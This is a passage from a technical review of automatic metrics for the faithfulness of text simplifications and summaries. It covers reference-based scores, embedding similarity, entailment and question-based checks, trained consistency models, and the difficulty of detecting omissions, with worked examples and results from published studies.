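These three metrics measure agreement with a reference, so an output can gain points by repeating the reference's errors. In an invented example, the source is "Officials inaugurated the bridge on Tuesday" and the reference is "Experts said officials opened the bridge". The reference omits the day and adds experts whom the source does not mention, as some of the Newsela editors did. The table shows scores for three possible outputs, using single words only.

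| Output | F_add | F_keep | F_del | SARI | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials opened the bridge on Tuesday. | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Experts said officials opened the bridge on Tuesday. | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Experts said officials opened the bridge. | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The faithful output has the lowest SARI score, 0.58. Inventing the experts raises the score to 0.75, and dropping the day raises it to 1. SARI uses the source only to work out which words the system added, kept or deleted. It does not check whether the source supports the additions.

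*Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) describes the same problem for ROUGE, whose score rises if the reference and the output share a detail that is missing from the source. Such references are common. In XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by journalists, Maynez and colleagues found that 76.9% of these summaries contained content the article did not support.

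Even with a correct reference, a wrong fact may lower the score no more than a harmless synonym does. Suppose the reference is "The shelter has 100 cats and 200 dogs". An output that replaces "has" with "houses" and one that replaces "100 cats" with "200 cats" each match seven of the eight words, so both get a ROUGE-1 score of 0.875.

### Agreement with human labels

Devaraj and colleagues compared SARI with their annotators' labels for each system. The table lists the Spearman correlations, which would be clearly negative for a useful metric.

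| System and data | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dress, Wikilarge | 0.038 | −0.041 | 0.156 |
| EditNTS, Wikilarge | 0.011 | −0.275 | 0.034 |
| ControlTS, Wikilarge | 0.002 | −0.054 | 0.262 |
| Access, Wikilarge | 0.035 | −0.026 | 0.057 |
| T5, Wikilarge | −0.050 | 0.134 | 0.027 |
| Dress, Newsela | 0.105 | 0.267 | 0.258 |
| EditNTS, Newsela | −0.144 | −0.103 | −0.183 |
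| T5, Newsela | −0.020 | −0.124 | 0.078 |

All the correlations are weak, and 14 of the 24 are positive, meaning that outputs with worse errors tended to get slightly higher scores. However, the signs are weak evidence because the percentages in the study suggest that annotators labelled only about 110 to 150 outputs per system and collection. In samples of that size, correlations between roughly −0.18 and 0.18 can easily arise by chance. Only five values fall outside this range, and three of those are positive. The correlation for substitutions by T5 on Wikilarge is almost meaningless because only about two outputs had such an error.

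The competition run by Ondov and colleagues tested SARI under better conditions, with newer language models and four human-written references for every sentence. Metrics that count n-grams still mostly correlated poorly with experts' ratings of accuracy and simplicity. SARI and SAMSA, the two metrics designed for simplification, did worst, while BERTScore did much better.

The scores and ratings differ widely for two sets of outputs. The accuracy rating combines completeness and faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

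| Outputs | SARI | BLEU | Experts' accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline PLABA_1 | 35.90 | 28.95 | 94.87 |
| Competition entry PT3M_1 | 34.47 | 30.30 | 12.61 |

SARI gives the two entries almost the same score, and BLEU gives a higher score to the one that the experts considered nearly worthless. Ondov and colleagues commissioned no references for the following year's competition and spent the money on more human evaluation.

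Maynez and colleagues had already found the same weakness in ROUGE in 2020, using summarisation systems that predate today's language models. ROUGE-1 correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.197, and ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L both at 0.162. BERTScore, computed against the reference, reached 0.190. One summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith wrongly called him Nigel, described him as the leader of UKIP and said he had already been elected mayor of London. It scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, well above the best system's average of 38.4.

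Maynez and colleagues also chose among four systems' summaries for each article, using a model that estimates whether the article supports the summary. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system. But ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so a developer who looked only at ROUGE would have rejected the improvement.

*FEQA* (2020) found a weak correlation between ROUGE and faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail, another collection of news summaries, but no significant correlation on XSum. Katwe and colleagues sampled 50 articles from each collection and found that 83% of the words in the CNN/DailyMail references also occurred in the article, compared with 61% for XSum. When a reference copies more from the article, a summary that agrees with the reference is more likely to agree with the article too.

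Results are not always this poor. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), ROUGE and BERTScore correlated moderately with human judgements (0.376 to 0.527), although other metrics did better.

### Jaccard similarity

Comparing an output directly with its source avoids the problem of faulty references. The simplest way is Jaccard similarity, which treats each text as a set of words and ignores their order and repetitions. For word sets A and B,

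J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in at least one. Applied to the lower-cased words of the three toy pairs, it gives these scores:

| Toy pair | Words in both | Words in at least one | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel (deletion) | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Alaska (insertion) | 7 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Cats and dogs (substitution) | 7 | 8 | 0.875 |

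The sentence with the wrong number of cats has the highest score even though it contradicts its source, while "I bought it", which is vague but true, has the lowest. Because "200" already occurs in the source, the two sets of words differ only in that the output's set lacks "100". If the output had swapped the numbers, giving the shelter 200 cats and 100 dogs, the sets would be identical and the score would be a perfect 1.

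Jaccard similarity also stays the same when the source and output are swapped. A system that adds "to Alaska" and one that removes it from a longer sentence both score 0.78, so the score alone cannot distinguish an insertion from a deletion.

Katwe and colleagues treat low overlap with the source as a warning sign. For each summary, they calculate the share of word pairs that do not occur in the article, divide it by the same share for the reference summary, and cube the result. A value above 2 means a high risk of hallucination. On CNN/DailyMail, this method flagged 22 of 50 summaries by the Pegasus model. But new word pairs are often paraphrases, and a false sentence that reuses the article's wording would go undetected.

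### Embeddings and BERTScore

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a word or text. Texts with related meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

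GloVe has one fixed vector for each word, and averaging these gives a vector for the sentence. The average does not depend on word order, so the sentence with the numbers swapped would again get a perfect score. ELMo takes a word's context into account, and Sentence-BERT produces a vector for the whole sentence. All three methods reduce the sentence to a single vector before the comparison, and changing one word may move that vector very little.

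BERTScore compares words instead of whole sentences. The language model BERT, or a similar one, gives each word a vector that depends on its context. (Rare words may be split into pieces.) The metric then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. If the source has word vectors x₁, x₂, … and the output has y₁, y₂, …, all scaled to length 1, the formulas are

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

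P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ),

where |x| and |y| are the numbers of words. R, the recall, is low if words in the source have no good match in the output, which points to a deletion. P, the precision, is low if words in the output have no good match in the source, which points to an insertion. The commonly reported F1 score combines the two and loses this distinction. Zhang and colleagues defined the metric for comparisons with a reference, but it works the same way with a source.

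A substitution may hardly affect any of these numbers. Suppose that in the shelter sentence seven source words have matches with similarity 1, and "100" is matched to "200" with similarity 0.9 because both are numbers in similar positions. Recall is then (7 + 0.9)/8, or 0.988. In a 40-word sentence with the same single error, it would be 0.998.

Raw scores tend to lie close together, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (R − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. This makes the scores easier to read without changing how outputs rank. They also describe an optional weighting that makes rare words count more.

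"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" tested the metric mainly on translations and image captions, where it agreed with human ratings better than earlier metrics did. Those ratings were of overall quality, so the agreement does not show how well BERTScore detects a particular wrong fact.

### Why deletions lower the score most

Devaraj and colleagues tested five similarity measures against their annotators' labels, comparing each simplified sentence with its original.

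| Measure | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | −0.400 | −0.748 | −0.125 |
| Cosine, Sentence-BERT | −0.375 | −0.724 | −0.182 |
| Cosine, ELMo | −0.325 | −0.582 | −0.065 |
| Cosine, GloVe | −0.315 | −0.620 | −0.066 |
| Jaccard | −0.385 | −0.695 | −0.101 |

All five metrics track deletions well, insertions moderately and substitutions hardly at all. Plain word counting comes close to BERTScore for deletions and beats GloVe and ELMo in every column.

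Length explains much of the result for deletions. If an output only removes words from its source, its Jaccard similarity is exactly the share of distinct words that remain, so removing half of them gives 0.5. BERTScore's recall also falls, because the words for the missing content no longer have a close match. Outputs with more serious deletions are usually shorter, as the human simplifications were. T5's Newsela outputs were on average 1.5% longer than the originals when annotators saw no deletion, 28% shorter with label 1 and 46% shorter with label 2. The other systems followed the same pattern, except Access, whose outputs stayed close to the original length whatever the label.

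A correlation of −0.748 therefore mainly shows that these metrics fall when a lot of text is missing. They don't measure whether the missing text was important. Two human simplifications in the study show this. The licence sentence without "in the Modified Version" has deletion label 2, but it keeps 21 of the original's 24 distinct words, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.875. The sentence without the titles of the musician's records has only label 1, but it also rephrases the rest, and its similarity is 7/19, or 0.37. A similarity threshold low enough to accept the harmless deletion would also accept the harmful one.

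Short but serious deletions also occur in system outputs. Devaraj and colleagues found several cases in which T5 removed a single word or short phrase that was crucial to the meaning.

Insertions lower the scores because the new words have no counterpart in the source, but a short insertion lowers them only slightly. A substitution often replaces one word with another of the same kind, so the length and topic stay the same.

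Good rewording can lower similarity scores more than an error does. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to simplify summaries of computer science papers, then asked experts to revise the simplifications. For the 47 summaries that the experts completed, BERTScore between the original and the simplification was 0.991 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.903 for the experts. BLEU was 0.949 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.349 for the experts. The experts had instructions to preserve technical terms and the strength of scientific claims. Im and Färber point out that the experts' deliberate rewording may have reduced the overlap while keeping the meaning, so the higher scores do not show that GPT-4o-mini's versions are better.

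Devaraj and colleagues note that some simplification systems use similarity scores as a reward in training or to choose among candidate outputs. This can discourage a system from cutting too much, but it does little to prevent the system from changing a number.

### Training embeddings to notice changed facts

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tried to correct this weakness through training. The test used 8,327 groups of three texts: an original, a rewrite that keeps its facts but changes the style, and a near-copy with one altered fact. One original is about charged particles moving near a magnesium surface, and its near-copy changes the metal to beryllium.

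Before training, the embedding model gave the near-copy a higher similarity to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The average cosine similarity was 0.992 for near-copies and 0.827 for rewrites. This is a hard test for the embedding model, because a language model wrote the rewrites with instructions to expand the text, and they average 574 words against 116 for the originals. Rewrites that expanded the original more had lower similarity, but even for the quarter of rewrites that expanded it least, near-copies scored 0.12 higher on average.

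Adeola then trained the model on 66,610 other groups to place each original closer to its rewrite than to its near-copy. Average similarity to the original rose to 0.982 for rewrites and fell to 0.949 for near-copies. However, the rewrite scored higher than the near-copy in only 29% of cases. The averages look better than this because the gap between the two scores was usually larger in those cases than in the rest.

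The trained model did worse on real summaries. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, and experts rated each summary for consistency with its article. Higher ratings are better here, so a good metric correlates positively with them. The correlation between the ratings and the similarity of article and summary fell from 0.206 before training to 0.020 afterwards.

Adeola attributes this mainly to omissions. The rewrites in the training data keep every fact, so the model learned to treat two texts as equivalent only if they contain the same facts. A faithful summary can leave facts out, as long as all the facts it includes come from the source. The experts gave one summary about the footballer Yoshinori Muto and Chelsea the top consistency rating of 5, but its similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after training because the article contained further details. Simplifications that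 leave out minor details would lose similarity for the same reason.

Shared names also led to high similarity scores for inconsistent summaries. A summary of an article about Liverpool combined the names of real players and staff with false claims about Raheem Sterling and drug use. Experts rated its consistency 2 out of 5, but training raised its similarity from 0.41 to 0.89.

Training helped in some cases. One summary claimed that the footballer Filipe Luís said he did not think he was a player for Atlético Madrid. The article did not report this, and the summary's similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.64 after training. The similarity of a dense but accurate summary about Leicester City rose from 0.54 to 0.94. But the model also became worse at separating contradiction from support. On a set of short sentence pairs, average similarity rose from 0.30 to 0.80 for contradictory pairs and from 0.52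 to 0.89 for pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, so the gap shrank from 0.22 to 0.08.

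## Metrics that test whether the source supports the output

A wrong number in the output hardly changes a similarity score. Consistency metrics address this weakness by estimating whether the source supports each part of the output. Most compare the output directly with its source, so faulty references don't affect them.

### Entailment between sentences

Many of these metrics rely on natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). For example, "The shelter houses 100 cats" entails "The shelter houses cats", contradicts "The shelter has no animals" and is neutral towards "The shelter is in Leeds". An NLI model returns a probability for each of the three labels. Insertions are often neutral towards the source and substitutions often contradict it, so a low probability of entailment can reveal either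 error.

Early attempts to check summaries this way did little better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blame the length of the texts, since NLI models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences. They gave one such model a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support. The model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Their own metric, SummaC, works on smaller pieces:

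1. It splits the source and the output into sentences.
2. It runs an NLI model on every pair of a source sentence and an output sentence.
3. For each output sentence, it keeps the highest entailment probability, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best.
4. It averages these values over the output.

The three summary sentences in the example get 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would score 0.985.

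The highest value from the NLI model may be wrong, so a second version, SummaC-Conv, sorts all of a sentence's entailment probabilities into 50 bins and uses a small trained layer to turn the counts into a score. On six collections of labelled news summaries, its balanced accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simple version and 50% for guessing.

Both versions can reject faithful sentences that combine facts. Suppose a source reads "Ito runs the shelter. It houses 100 cats." The output "Ito runs a shelter with 100 cats" follows from the two sentences together but from neither alone. Laban and colleagues tried comparing each output sentence with two source sentences at a time, but this barely changed the accuracy (74.7%).

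### Entailment of single relations

Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, break sentences down further. Their metric, DAE, uses a parser to find the grammatical relations in the output, such as the one between a verb and its subject. If the source is "The dog chased the cat" and the output is "The cat chased the dog", the output has the same words but swaps the subject and object of "chased", so neither relation matches the source.

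DAE uses a fine-tuned language model to estimate the probability that the source entails each relation in a sentence, then averages these probabilities. Goyal and Durrett define a sentence as unfaithful if even one relation is unsupported, but they chose the average because using the lowest probability gave very unstable results. A sentence with four supported relations and one unsupported one can therefore score 0.8.

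In some examples, DAE found wrong pairings of subject and object that an NLI model missed because the output shared so many words with the source. DAE was also tested on 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence. It scored the correct sentence higher in 83.6% of pairs, close to the 83.9% that people achieved. The best NLI model reached 82.0%.

DAE is less reliable when the output uses synonyms. In one case, it gave a low score to a correct replacement of "variations" with "changes". This is a serious drawback for simplification, which consists largely of such replacements. The relations also do not mark negation or quantifiers such as "all", so the language model can detect these only from the surrounding words.

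### Questions answered from both texts

If an output agrees with its source, a question should have the same answer in both. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a score with two parts.

For precision, QuestEval picks out the names and nouns in the output and generates a question for each, with that name or noun as the expected answer. A question-answering model then answers the questions from the source. The score is

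Precision = (1/n) Σ F1(aᵢ, rᵢ),

where n is the number of questions, rᵢ is the expected answer to question i and aᵢ is the answer from the source. F1 here measures the words that the two answers share.

For recall, QuestEval generates questions from the source and estimates whether the output answers them:

Recall = Σ wⱼ(1 − uⱼ) / Σ wⱼ,

where uⱼ is the probability that the output contains no answer to question j, and wⱼ is the question's estimated importance. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts.

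Scialom and colleagues don't compare the answers' wording when measuring recall because correct answers can be worded too differently. "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" mean the same thing but share no words, so their F1 is 0. Without this comparison, however, an output gets full credit for recall even if its answer is wrong.

On the SummEval summaries, QuestEval's correlation with experts' consistency ratings was 0.42, compared with 0.11 for ROUGE-1 and 0.09 for BERTScore, each using one reference. QuestEval's precision component alone had a correlation of 0.465, so including recall slightly lowered the correlation.

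### How one wrong number can escape

Entailment metrics and question-based metrics can both miss a substitution. In one example, the source is "The shelter houses 100 cats and 200 dogs", and the output changes 100 to 200.

An NLI model should give this pair a low entailment probability. But Goyal and Durrett point out that NLI models tend to predict entailment when two texts share many words, and only one word differs here. Even if the model scores this sentence correctly, averaging can hide the error. If the sentence scores 0.05 and the output's other nine sentences each score 0.98, the output scores 0.89. A faithful output with seven sentences at 0.98 and three heavily reworded ones at 0.6 scores only 0.87, so the metric ranks the output with the wrong number higher.

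A question-based metric catches the error only if one of its questions is about the number of cats. Four possible questions are:

| Question from the output | Expected answer | Answer from the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What houses the cats and dogs? | shelter | shelter | 1 |
| Which animals live there besides dogs? | cats | cats | 1 |
| Which animals live there besides cats? | dogs | dogs | 1 |
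| How many cats live there? | 200 | 100 | 0 |

With only the first three questions, precision is 1. The fourth lowers it to 0.75. Recall does not detect the error, because the output does answer how many cats there are, so recall is 1 and the final score is 0.86. If the expected answer were "200 cats" instead of "200", the source's "100 cats" would share one of two words and still earn half a point.

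You and Guo (2025), in *PlainQAFact*, report a case from their own question-based metric. A summary of a medical article compared a system's performance with that of physicians but gave part of the numerical range as 0, a value not in the source. The metric generated a question about the physicians instead of the numbers, and the answers matched, so it missed the error.

### Models trained to score support

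Another approach is to train a model to detect unsupported text. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduces FactCC, which classifies a single output sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the whole source. It can therefore, in principle, combine facts from several source sentences or resolve pronouns. Its training examples come from automatic changes to source sentences, such as swapped names and numbers.

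AlignScore uses a language model fine-tuned on a range of tasks, including NLI and question answering. It divides the source into chunks and the output into claims, scores every claim against every chunk, and averages the claims' best scores. SummaC's procedure is similar, but AlignScore uses longer pieces of the source and broader training. MiniCheck is a classifier fine-tuned on artificial examples to check single sentences. One version accepts sources of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

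Laban and colleagues compared several of the older metrics in 2021. The table gives their balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Metric | FactCC's test set | XSum summaries | Average of six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 75.9 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| DAE | 75.9 | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| QuestEval | 66.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| SummaC-Conv | 89.5 | 66.4 | 74.4 |

These metrics' accuracy depends heavily on the texts. FactCC and DAE do fairly well on FactCC's test set, which uses CNN/DailyMail articles, but perform close to chance on XSum, whose summaries reword their articles more. QuestEval's accuracy varies less across datasets, but it is slow, processing about 23 documents a minute compared with 433 for SummaC-Conv.

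### Results on simplified sentences

Devaraj and colleagues tested FactCC and DAE on simplifications in 2022, using the same human labels as for the similarity metrics. For DAE, averaging the scores of one, three or five relations per sentence instead of all of them made little difference.

| Metric | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.311 | 0.418 | 0.165 |
| DAE | 0.109 to 0.115 | 0.213 to 0.217 | 0.271 to 0.277 |
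| Jaccard similarity | −0.385 | −0.695 | −0.101 |

The correlations for FactCC and DAE are positive because Devaraj and colleagues used the estimated probability of an error as the score, whereas Jaccard similarity falls when there are errors. Only the sizes of the correlations are therefore comparable. Both metrics tracked insertions and deletions less well than Jaccard similarity did. The result for deletions is unsurprising, since neither metric checks for missing content.

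DAE did better on substitutions, at about 0.27, than the best similarity measure, Sentence-BERT, at 0.182. This fits DAE's design, because a substitution often changes how words relate to each other while leaving most of them in place. But 0.27 is too weak for checking individual sentences. FactCC's result is more disappointing, because it tracked real substitutions worse than insertions or deletions even though most of the errors in its training data were substitutions. However, substitutions were rare in many of these texts and some human labels were unreliable, which limits how well any metric could do.

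### Easy and hard cases

A metric can agree with human labels without checking the facts if unfaithful outputs also differ from faithful ones in surface features. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this possibility on summaries of news, dialogues, medical conversations and other texts. The six metrics they used were QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval and ChatGPT-DA. UniEval uses a fine-tuned language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the output. ChatGPT-DA prompts a general language model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to rate a summary's consistency with its source.

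Ramprasad and Wallace first trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from surface features alone:

- how many word pairs the summary shares with the source
- how many of its names also occur in the source
- how similar its sentences are to source sentences
- what share of its words and sentences are new
- how much shorter it is than the source

The network returns a probability that a summary is faithful, and its confidence is how far that probability is from 0.5. A summary is easy if the network labels it correctly with high confidence, and hard if the network labels it incorrectly and its confidence isn't very low. The rest are medium. A summary that shares nearly all its words with the source but gets one date wrong, for example, will probably be hard.

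All six metrics had their highest AUROC on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply on the medium ones. The other four dropped less on those but also performed poorly on the hard ones. This suggests that the metrics rely partly on the same surface features as the network. Some of the drop may instead come from annotation errors. If annotators mislabelled an otherwise easy summary, the network's correct prediction would count as wrong, and the summary would end up in the hard group.

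### Harmless rewording and real corrections

Ramprasad and Wallace also tested how the scores responded to changes in the summaries. They took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with as few edits as possible. A good metric should score the corrected versions higher than the originals. They then had a GPT model reword the unfaithful summaries without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them, simplifying them or reordering their sentences. A good metric should score these versions about the same as the originals.

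QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after the corrections. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after these edits than after the corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval also had trouble with negation. In one summary, an author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day. The rewrite used two negations, saying that the author did not realise that the test was not on that day. Rewrites of this kind often lowered the scores, even though the meaning was the same.

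Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised most metrics' scores, often by at least as much as correcting an error did. Averaging helps explain this. A summary with a faithful sentence scored 0.9 and an unfaithful one scored 0.1 averages 0.5. Adding a copied source sentence that scores 1 raises the average to 0.67, although the error is still there. This increase makes sense if the score measures the share of supported content, but it misleads anyone using the score to detect errors. Ramprasad and Wallace found that appending even sentences with no factual content raised most metrics' scores.

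ChatGPT-DA was the most robust of the six. It consistently preferred the corrected summaries and reacted little to the other changes.

Its weakness is that the language model may rely on its own knowledge instead of the source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used claims from Wikipedia, false versions of these claims, and articles altered to support the false versions. If an altered article placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, a summary that put it in Rome would be faithful and one that put it in Paris would not.

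GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and 3.1% with the altered ones. The average gap between the two scores also narrowed significantly, so a fixed threshold would separate supported from unsupported summaries less well. The model still ranked most pairs correctly, and newer language models may behave differently. But the problem could affect summaries of fiction, of recent events missing from the model's training data, or of sources that contain mistakes.

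### Long documents

Long sources make checking harder because the evidence for one sentence may be scattered over many pages. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) repeated the rewording tests on science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and collections of computer science papers. Average source length ranged from about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens.

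Most of the metrics cannot process that much text at once, so Mujahid and colleagues retrieved the most similar source sentences, along with their neighbours, for each summary sentence. They scored the summary sentence against each passage, kept the highest score, and averaged these scores over the summary. The table shows mean scores for the court judgments before and after four kinds of rewriting by GPT-4o. BARTScore, which the earlier stress test did not include, measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source.

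| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | With synonyms | With an unrelated source sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| SummaC, simple version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

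Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores by more than a quarter, while MiniCheck and UniEval scores changed much less. Legal texts were the most difficult for the metrics and the computer science papers were the least, perhaps because the same information often appears in several papers.

MiniCheck and UniEval appeared to fail badly on rewrites that added negations but were supposed to keep the meaning. For the court judgments, MiniCheck's score fell from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval's from 0.82 to 0.39. However, an automatic check by Mujahid and colleagues found that 54% to 68% of the sentences in these rewrites contradicted the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for the other kinds of rewriting. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a rewrite can preserve the meaning of the whole summary even if single sentences seem to contradict it. This is hard to accept given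 their own example, in which the original summary states that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluids and the rewrite states that they do not. A lower score is correct for rewrites like this one.

The amount of retrieved text also affected the scores. When Mujahid and colleagues added two neighbouring sentences on each side of the retrieved one, AlignScore's average for the court judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64, while SummaC-Conv's hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.34. The study has no human labels for these summaries, so it can't show whether the higher scores are more accurate. But a threshold chosen for one setup may not suit another. For example, the simple version of SummaC averaged 0.38 on the court judgments and 0.13 on the stories, even though people wrote both sets of summaries.

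### Explanations that the source does not contain

Simplified texts often need information that their sources leave out. You and Guo studied 200 plain-language summaries that medical researchers had written of their own work. Annotators with a biomedical education classified 44% of the sentences as added explanations, such as definitions and background. About two thirds of these explanations had no matching content in the scientific abstract. A metric that checks only for support in the abstract would probably give these unmatched explanations low scores, even if they are correct and useful.

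It also has trouble telling correct explanations from false ones, since the abstract supports neither. You and Guo had GPT-4o write false versions of the sentences and tested how well metrics distinguished them from the originals. When their question-based metric used only the abstracts, its AUROC was 0.948 for sentences that simplified the source but 0.727 for explanations.

The full metric, PlainQAFact, first uses a classifier to separate simplified content from explanations. It checks simplified content against the abstract alone. For explanations, it also retrieves passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work, which raised the AUROC for explanations from 0.727 to 0.810. On complete summaries, PlainQAFact reached 0.964, the same as an older question-based metric that used no outside sources. GPT-4o reached 0.992, although it had also written the false versions.

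PlainQAFact did much worse on another collection, whose summaries came from language models. Its AUROC there was 0.661, compared with 0.864 for QuestEval. You and Guo attribute this partly to unreliable labels, but they also found that their metric often overlooked numbers.

Outside sources can also be irrelevant. One summary correctly described a contraceptive patch as a small adhesive square worn on the skin. PlainQAFact retrieved a passage about dressings for skin grafts, got an answer about gauze and gave the sentence a low score.

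Whether a correct explanation should count as an error depends partly on how common false additions are. Laban and colleagues count every unsupported addition as an inconsistency, even an accurate one. They justify this with Maynez and colleagues' finding that most additions by summarisation systems were false. That was a sensible shortcut for systems from 2020, but it is poorly suited to text in which medical researchers explain their own work to patients.

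Whether an addition is an error also depends on what it adds. Suppose a source reports that bronchodilators reduced patients' symptoms. "Bronchodilators, which widen the airways, reduced symptoms" adds general knowledge that a textbook can confirm. This is still an insertion, but there is little reason to call it an error if it is true and the reader needs it. "Bronchodilators reduced symptoms in children" adds a claim about the study. If the source does not mention children, this is an error even if the drugs do help children, because readers will believe that the study showed it. Vendeville and colleagues make a similar distinction when they treat necessary definitions as clarifications.

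This rule is difficult to automate. You and Guo's annotators agreed only moderately on whether a sentence contained outside information (kappa 0.43), and PlainQAFact's classifier was trained on their labels. Checking every sentence against outside sources would remove the need to classify them, but it could miss real errors. If a passage states that water has a smell, an encyclopedia would support an output that contradicts the passage by calling water odourless. When You and Guo retrieved outside text for every sentence, the AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.932.

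## Why omissions escape support checks

Most consistency metrics take each statement in the output and look for support in the source, so they don't check for facts that the output leaves out. Omissions are often the most common error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes, which are programs that draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. In those audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

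### A missing exception

Suppose a leaflet reads "Take one tablet twice a day. Take it with food. Do not take it if you have kidney disease." It contains four facts: the dose, the frequency, the food and the exception. The table shows three possible simplifications.

| Output | Facts in output | Shared facts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet twice a day with food. | 3 | 3 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
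| Take one tablet twice a day. Do not take it if you have kidney disease. | 3 | 3 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Take one tablet three times a day with food. Do not take it if you have kidney disease. | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

A support check measures only precision. It catches the wrong frequency in the third output but gives the first output a perfect score, even though the first could harm a patient with kidney disease.

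Leaving out the exception can even raise the score. Suppose a metric averages sentence scores, and an output's three sentences score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.70. The last sentence states the exception and scores lower because the system reworded it. The whole output scores 0.88, but without the exception it would score 0.975.

A support check is more likely to catch an omitted exception if the source states it in the same sentence as the instruction it limits. "Take the tablets unless you have kidney disease" does not entail "Take the tablets", because the shorter instruction also covers people with kidney disease. A strict entailment model should reject the shorter instruction, though a weaker one may accept it because of the shared words.

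Fox and colleagues at the evaluation company Composo tested a support check on 495 pairs of medical notes, each made up of a complete note and a copy with one error. A language model judged whether the transcript supported everything in each note. The researchers measured how often the flawed copy got the worse verdict, counting ties as half. The result was 0.875 when the copy contained an added or altered fact and 0.500, exactly chance, when a fact was missing.

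### Coverage and importance

Reversing the check, by listing the facts in the source and looking for each one in the output, measures coverage but doesn't separate harmful omissions from those a summary is supposed to make. If a report contains 200 facts, a summary with the ten most important ones has a recall of 0.05, and so does a summary with ten trivial ones. The first two leaflet outputs also have the same recall, although losing the exception is worse than losing the advice about food. Adeola's embedding model was trained to treat every missing fact as an error, so it failed on real summaries, which leave out most of their source.

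A detector therefore also has to identify which facts are important. Fox and colleagues built one that lists the facts in a transcript, grades each as critical, supporting or peripheral, and checks whether each one appears in the note. The table shows how the results depend on which missing facts trigger a flag. The first row comes from a simpler system, which checks a longer list of facts without grading them.

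| A note is flagged if it lacks | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any fact | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| A critical or supporting fact | 59.0% | 35.7% |
| A critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |

Even the "complete" notes lack some minor facts, so a detector that flags every missing fact is useless. Restricting it to critical facts removes most false alarms, but it misses three quarters of the omissions, including 60% of the critical ones. Averaging coverage over all facts doesn't help either, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. On a subset of the notes, average coverage was 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission.

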